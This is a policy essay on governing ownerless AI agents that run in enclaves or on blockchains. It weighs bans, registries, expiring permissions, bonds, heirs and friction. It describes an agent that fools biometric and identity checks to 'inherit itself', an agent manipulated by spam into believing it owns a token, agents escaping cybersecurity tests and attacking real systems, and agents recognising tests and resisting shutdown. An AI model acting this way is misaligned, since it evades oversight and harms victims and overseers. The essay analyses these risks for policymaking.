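Courts and authorities are more likely to make some mistakes when an agent has no owner. The hash in an enclave's quote identifies only the program, so if the code is public, an order against every machine with that hash could stop hundreds of harmless agents running the same program. The rented machine may also hold other customers' sealed work, which the machine's owner cannot tell apart from the agent. Even shutting down the right agent could hurt holders of a token it promotes, because the token's price would probably collapse once the promotion stopped.

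A careful order would name one machine and one wallet address, expire soon unless the judge renewed it, and tell anyone affected how to object. In US federal courts, a private claimant who wants an emergency order must usually put up money in case the order turns out to be wrong. That money compensates only the parties to the case, so an outsider who lost work stored on the agent's machine might have to sue separately.

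## Should ownerless agents be banned, registered or tolerated?

The best option is probably a narrow ban on deliberately releasing an agent that nobody can stop, combined with identity checks by companies that rent out computing. Registration alone would mostly reach people who are already willing to answer for their agents. Someone who plans to launch an agent and disappear will not register it, name an heir or buy insurance, so safeguards have to work without that person's cooperation.

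### Why people build them

For *Trustless Autonomy* (2025), Hu, Liu and Rong interviewed 13 people with experience of putting AI agents on blockchains and in enclaves. They found participants by emailing known developers and asking them for referrals, and interviewed each one for 60 to 90 minutes. They also transcribed ten public talks and panels, eight of them from a 2025 Ethereum summit, and sorted all the material by theme.

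The developers' main motive was distrust of other people. One said that "AIs are not going to trick people like humans do". Another said buyers trust an agent that holds its own keys because no insider can suddenly sell everything. Some distrusted the companies that run centralised systems. Others wanted an agent to carry out a DAO's decisions without someone getting up at 3 a.m. to sign a transaction.

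The interviewees also had doubts. One pointed out that the agents' models do not run on a blockchain and that the agents interact on centralised platforms. A developer described how people had spammed a Spore.fun agent with posts about "Betty's token" until it believed it owned the token. Another interviewee compared the risks of an agent beyond human intervention to "putting nuclear codes in a vulnerable database". The same person accepted legal responsibility for an agent whose token a stranger had launched, because the interviewee's team could still run or stop the agent.

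Hu and colleagues argue that an enclave that keeps corrupt insiders away from a language model also keeps out anyone who could correct the model's mistakes. Adding a kill switch, they argue, would defeat the purpose because it would leave a human in control.

That seems too strong for most of the motives they found. Somebody with a switch that can only turn the agent off cannot take its money or change its votes. They could still abuse the switch, for example by betting against the agent's token and then shutting the agent down, but requiring three of five people to agree would make this harder. One interviewee suggested a similar group that could approve an agent's upgrades or freeze it. Only a launcher who wants the agent to withstand governments has a strong reason to leave out every switch, since a government could pressure whoever held one.

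The study shows what some builders want, but not how common each motive is. The sample was small and relied on referrals, and several interviewees worked for companies that sell the infrastructure these agents use. The interviews also focused on people who build agents rather than people who have lost money to them.

### Which proposals bind a launcher who refuses?

| Proposal | How it is meant to work | Does it bind a launcher who refuses to cooperate? |
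|---|---|---|
| **Identifiers tied to a person** | Services can trace an agent to its owner | Only if services turn away agents without one |
| **On-chain registries** | Anyone can look up an agent's identity and record | Only if suppliers insist on registration |
| **Expiring permissions** | A human must keep renewing the agent's access | Yes, if suppliers enforce the expiry; no, if it is only in the agent's code |
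| **Bonds or insurance** | Somebody else holds money for victims | Only if suppliers ask for proof |
| **Named heirs** | Another person takes over when the owner dies | No |
| **Monitoring and friction** | Suppliers watch for suspicious agents and slow them down | Yes, at every supplier that takes part |
| **Rules built into protocols** | A network's software refuses forbidden actions | Yes, on that network |
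| **Ban on deliberate release** | Releasing an unstoppable agent is an offence | In law, yes; in practice, only if someone can find them or their suppliers |

### Identifiers and registries

To get an identifier tied to a person, the owner would prove who they are to an issuer, which would give their agent a digital credential. The agent would present the credential whenever it opened an account or rented a machine. If the agent harmed somebody, a court could order the issuer to name the owner. This would close the accountability gap for agents that have a credential, but not the incapacitation gap.

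ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard, would instead help people deal with agents they have no prior reason to trust. As Hu and colleagues describe it, the standard sets up three registries on the blockchain. The identity registry lets others find an agent, the reputation registry collects feedback from its customers, and the validation registry records checks on its work. Checks can be stricter when the stakes are higher. Customer feedback may be enough for an agent that orders pizza, while a medical diagnosis might call for validators who put up a deposit, or for proof of what is running in the agent's enclave.

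A registered agent may still have no identifiable owner, because a registration can lead to a blockchain address with no name attached. The sample agent could register, collect good ratings and still leave its 3,000 token holders with nobody to sue. If its ratings fell, it could register again under a new identity.

Chaffer's "Know Your Agent" proposal, which Hu and colleagues also discuss, would do more to restrict agents that misbehave. Each agent would have a score based on its behaviour, and decentralised computing networks could restrict or cut off agents with bad scores. This could affect an agent whose launcher never agreed to the scheme, provided the networks refused to serve agents without a score. NANDA, a project at MIT, would also record agents' interactions on a ledger. That would help investigators but could reveal a lot about the agents' users.

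### Permissions that expire

Under an expiring permission, the agent's credential would be valid for, say, 30 days, and a human would have to pass an identity check to renew it. If the launcher died, lost interest or vanished, the credential would expire and suppliers would stop serving the agent. The sample agent can pay its bills for about 18 years, but a host that enforced this rule would switch it off within 30 days of its last renewal.

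The host has to enforce the expiry date, because a launcher who writes the agent's code can leave the date out or let the agent renew its own permission. A host can refuse to run expired agents without the launcher's cooperation, but it needs a way to know that it is hosting an agent, which is difficult if the work is sealed in an enclave. It could avoid this problem by requiring every customer to renew, though that would inconvenience customers who don't run agents. Owners would also need a warning and a grace period, so that someone in hospital didn't lose a useful agent.

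Spore.fun's rule for shutting down agents with unpopular tokens needed no human to renew anything, but a successful fraud would have passed it.

### Bonds and insurance

Proposals for limited legal personality often include a bond or compulsory insurance to compensate victims. A bond could also give launchers a reason to keep an off switch. If a launcher had to deposit $100,000 before renting computing power and got it back only after shutting the agent down, giving up the switch would cost them the deposit.

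The difficulty is knowing when to return the money. A developer in the interview study said it is technically very hard to prove that someone has shut an agent down for good. The bonding company could wait a year before paying, or make the launcher liable for any copy that appeared later. Neither would deter a rich launcher who was willing to spend $100,000 on an art project. Insurance has a similar weakness, because the agent may keep running after the launcher stops paying the premiums and loses the cover. A host could deal with this by withdrawing the agent's permission to run when the policy ends.

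### Can an agent inherit itself?

An owner could name an heir for an agent, as people do for a house. Hu and Fangting test this idea with their fictional Ethereum standard, ERC-42424. They imagine a contest in which a "blue team" designs rules and a "red team" attacks them, and they used large language models to help play both sides. It has six stages:

1. **Blue team:** An owner starts an agent that pays its own costs and sends the owner its surplus every Friday. Owning the agent means nothing more than holding a key.
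2. **Red team:** The owner dies, and the agent keeps trading despite the family's will and court order.
3. **Blue team:** The standard requires every agent to have a human owner and a named heir. When a registry records the owner's death, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If the heir does not claim it, verified humans vote on a new steward. If too few people vote, the agent passes into common ownership.
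4. **Red team:** Attackers bribe people to certify that a living owner has died, and then take the agent. They can also conceal a real death to keep the agent's income. Worst of all, an automatic inheritance gives someone a reason to kill the owner.
5. **Blue team:** The registry now needs several independent witnesses, who lose a deposit if they lie. It delays transfers and gives a supposedly dead owner time to object. Owners and heirs face stricter checks that they are human, including biometric ones.
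6. **Red team:** The agent follows the rules. It buys identity credentials on a grey market, hires gig workers to pass the biometric checks, and presents a new wallet of its own as the human heir. When the real owner dies, the agent inherits itself. The registry shows a verified human owner, but nobody can arrange to meet them.

Hu and Fangting conclude that the contest never settles, because the blue team can respond only with a stricter check, which agents may learn to pass. Their scenario shows how a rule could fail, but not how likely it is to fail. An imperfect check can still be useful. A gig worker who must return every month to renew a permission costs more than one who appears once, and has more chances to become suspicious and tell someone.

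The more basic problem arises at stage 3, because the standard covers only agents that comply with it. A launcher who wants to leave an agent without an owner would not build a compliant one. An heir might also turn down an agent that loses $150 a day and faces fraud claims.

Hu and Fangting also draw on wildlife law, under which people can come to own wild animals by catching them. By analogy, whoever recaptured an ownerless agent could become its new owner and perhaps receive a bounty. Capture would not require the launcher's cooperation, but an enclave that works as intended would prevent it. A market in captured agents could also attract people who steal agents from living owners.

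### Dean Ball's case against a full ban

Dean Ball, writing in Hyperdimensional, considers ownerless agents inevitable because some of the abilities they need also make agents commercially useful, and he expects the others to emerge as models become more intelligent. He thinks people may one day regard deliberate release as a crime, but he opposes a full ban on the agents themselves. Some could do useful work, and an agent shut out of lawful business would have more reason to turn to crime. He compares a ban to the War on Drugs, which he believes made the problems of the drug trade worse.

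Ball wants every agent to have a lasting identifier, similar to an American's Social Security number. If an agent acts for a person, the identifier would make it traceable to that person. An ownerless agent would have its own identifier, so that businesses could deal with it as long as it obeyed the law, and blacklist it and freeze its assets if it committed crimes. Ball would still make it hard for ownerless agents to buy property or operate physical equipment, because he does not want one to buy the houses on his street and bulldoze them.

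He also considers tying the identifier to the model, so that one agent's crimes could get every ownerless agent running the same model blacklisted. He suggests that this would encourage the AIs that increasingly develop new models to align those models well. It would also punish agents that had done nothing wrong. Someone who launches an agent on an open-weight model might be able to escape the blacklist by altering the model's parameters so they no longer match.

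Ball's objection to a full ban is reasonable, but it also applies to his own blacklist, because a blacklisted agent has as much reason to turn to crime as a banned one. The threat of blacklisting might lead a flexible agent to choose honest work, but an agent with a fixed instruction to promote a token might carry on regardless. The scheme affects a launcher who refuses to get an identifier only if businesses reject agents without one. Ball admits that nobody is close to building the system and doubts that the US government could lead the work successfully.

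### Friction and protocol rules

Qu and colleagues favour monitoring and more friction in the services that agents use. For example, a cloud company might ask for a new identity check when a customer tries to rent a tenth machine in an hour, and a payment company might delay an unusual transfer until someone has reviewed it.

Suppliers can add friction without the launcher's consent, so it is one of the few proposals that pass the test. The interview study offers some support for it: a developer said that most agents today collapse if someone cuts off their data feeds or access to outside software. However, some hosts may not add friction. An agent with $1 million can afford to search for a host with few checks, and such a host may attract customers because it checks so little. Friction would work best against rapid copying, since an agent that needs a hundred machines is easier to notice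 than one that needs a single machine.

Hu and Rong want governance built into protocols, the technical rules that the computers on a network follow. In the interview study, Hu and colleagues compare this to the internet, which relies on shared standards and is not run by any single institution. A decentralised computing network could refuse any job without a valid credential, so nobody would have to find the launcher to enforce the rule. But the launcher could use another network, or copy the software and start one without the rule.

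Because a blockchain checks keys and not identities, it could exclude unregistered agents only by making every human prove that they are human.

Whoever writes a network's protocol rules gains power over everyone who uses it. Hu and Rong therefore say that these rules should meet four conditions: legitimacy, contestability, transparency and non-domination. If a network's software automatically blacklisted agents, legitimacy would depend on whether the network's engineers and largest token holders had any right to decide this for everyone else. Contestability would require a way to appeal against a mistaken blacklisting, and transparency would let people see the rule and how the network applied it. Non-domination, an idea from political philosophy, would mean that nobody could use the blacklist to exercise arbitrary power over others.

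These are good conditions, but they make protocol rules less automatic than they sound, because somebody has to hear each appeal and have the power to overrule the software. The blue team ran into the same problem at stage 5, when each improvement brought back another institution that blockchains were supposed to replace.

### Privacy and anonymous speech

Most people who would have to pass these identity checks have never launched an agent. Ball tries to limit the burden by separating speech from other activities. He would still allow anonymous social media accounts, but not anonymous orders for synthetic DNA or anonymous access to large amounts of computing power.

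A website could also check that a user is human without learning their name. An issuer would check the person once and give them a credential that reveals only that they are human. This protects anonymous speech, but it doesn't help the victims of an agent, who need the name of the person behind it. The issuer could keep the name and reveal it only under a court order, but hackers and repressive governments would have good reason to target its records. Biometric checks add another danger, because people cannot change their faces or irises after a leak.

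Limiting identity checks to large customers would spare most people. The sample agent spends $150 a day on inference and cloud computing, or $4,500 in 30 days, so it would avoid checks that applied only to customers spending more than $5,000 a month. A limit of $1,000 would catch it, along with many students and small businesses. Neither limit would affect somebody who ran a small model on a home computer, although that computer would have an owner who could turn it off.

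A duty to disclose that an agent is an AI, like the one in the EU AI Act, is less intrusive because the owner could remain anonymous unless a court had a reason to ask who they were.

### The November 2026 report on "sovereign agents"

Hayum, Egan and Withers's *Sovereign Agents* (2026) is a report from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. Euronews covered it in *'Sovereign AI agents' could evade every kill switch and threaten national security* (2026). It has the same main title as one of Hu and Rong's papers. According to a summary on an AI-written blog, *Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026), the report distinguishes two kinds of agent outside human control: persistent agents, which still pursue a fixed goal, and sovereign agents, which pursue their own survival indefinitely.

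To be minimally sovereign, an agent must be able to keep its own model and computing running and to change its own goals. Five more abilities would make it harder to contain: acquiring resources, spreading copies of itself, coordinating with other agents, resisting shutdown and improving itself. The sample agent would probably count as persistent rather than minimally sovereign, since nothing suggests that it has changed its goal of promoting a token. An agent can therefore be ownerless and cost people a lot of money without being sovereign in this sense.

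The report's most quoted line, "If sovereign agents are not already possible, they will be soon", is a forecast. Its main evidence comes from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta disclosed that their agents had got out of cybersecurity tests and attacked real systems. The UK's AI Security Institute reported similar attacks, and agents from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba reportedly escaped too. These cases are good evidence that agents can break out of a test and steal credentials, but much weaker evidence that an agent can survive by itself for long, because the agents had narrow goals and OpenAI's ran on the company's own computers throughout.

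Hermes lists five recommendations:

- Leading AI companies should cover sovereign agents in their safety frameworks and test for them.
- Lawmakers should require transparency and incident reports.
- Developers and government agencies should build isolated test environments and kill switches.
- Congress should make people who release sovereign agents liable for the harm that follows.
- Government and industry should set up a joint body like the Conficker Working Group.

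The first three mainly bind established companies. An agent could escape from one of these companies, but they wouldn't launch one under a false name. Liability applies in principle to someone who launches an agent and refuses to cooperate, but victims would still have to find someone who can pay them.

The last recommendation may be more useful against such a launcher. In 2009, companies and researchers formed the Conficker Working Group to fight a computer worm. They blocked internet addresses that its creators could have used to send the worm instructions, although millions of computers stayed infected. An ownerless agent doesn't need instructions from its creator, so a similar group would have to concentrate on hosting and payments. If one host found an agent, the group could warn the others before the agent moved.

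### The case for banning deliberate release

The strongest arguments for a ban come from people who want to prohibit more than deliberate release. In *Science* in 2024, Michael Cohen and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argued that governments should not let developers build sufficiently capable agents that plan over long periods. Such an agent may have an incentive to escape human control, because people could interfere with its goal. Safety tests may not reveal this, since the agent could recognise a test and behave well during it. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face argued in 2025 that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, because handing over more control increases the risks to people.

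Both arguments apply especially strongly to a launcher who destroys the off switch. That person permanently gives up all control, relying on tests that may have missed the danger, whereas a launcher who keeps the switch can still correct a mistake. The agent can also do harm without malfunctioning. Hu and Fangting point out that free-ranging cats kill an estimated 1.3 to 4 billion birds a year in the United States simply by being good hunters. The benefits of giving up the switch also look small, since most of the motives in the interview study would allow for a switch that can only turn the agent off.

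A ban would also fill a gap in criminal law. The person who launched an agent may escape conviction for its crimes if prosecutors cannot show that the launcher intended or foresaw them. If the release itself were an offence, prosecutors would only have to show that the launcher knowingly started an agent and set it up so that nobody could stop it. Police could also act before the launch, while the launcher still had the keys. The well-funded people who told Ball about their plans would be relatively easy to deter, because they have something to lose and have not kept their plans secret.

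Ball's War on Drugs comparison is a weaker objection to this kind of ban, because a law against releasing agents would not oblige businesses to refuse an agent that already existed, and so would not by itself push that agent into crime. Courts could still decide whether to shut down a particular agent based on the harm it was doing. A ban could also make sense even if such agents are inevitable, as Ball claims. Computer viruses are inevitable too, but countries still punish people who spread them, and there would probably be more viruses if they didn't.

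Defining the offence would be harder. It should not cover people who lose a key by accident, die without naming an heir or only publish code. The tee_hee_he experiment would be legal because its developers could unplug the machine, while the legality of Spore.fun would depend on whether its kill switch still worked. People who launch agents might add a switch for show, so the law would have to require one that somebody had tested and could use without the agent's consent.

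A ban would make the sample agent easier to stop, though an anonymous launcher could ignore it or move to a country without one. At present, police might not have sufficient grounds for a warrant to seize the rented machine. If releasing the agent were a crime, the machine would be evidence, and police could seize it before anyone identified the launcher.
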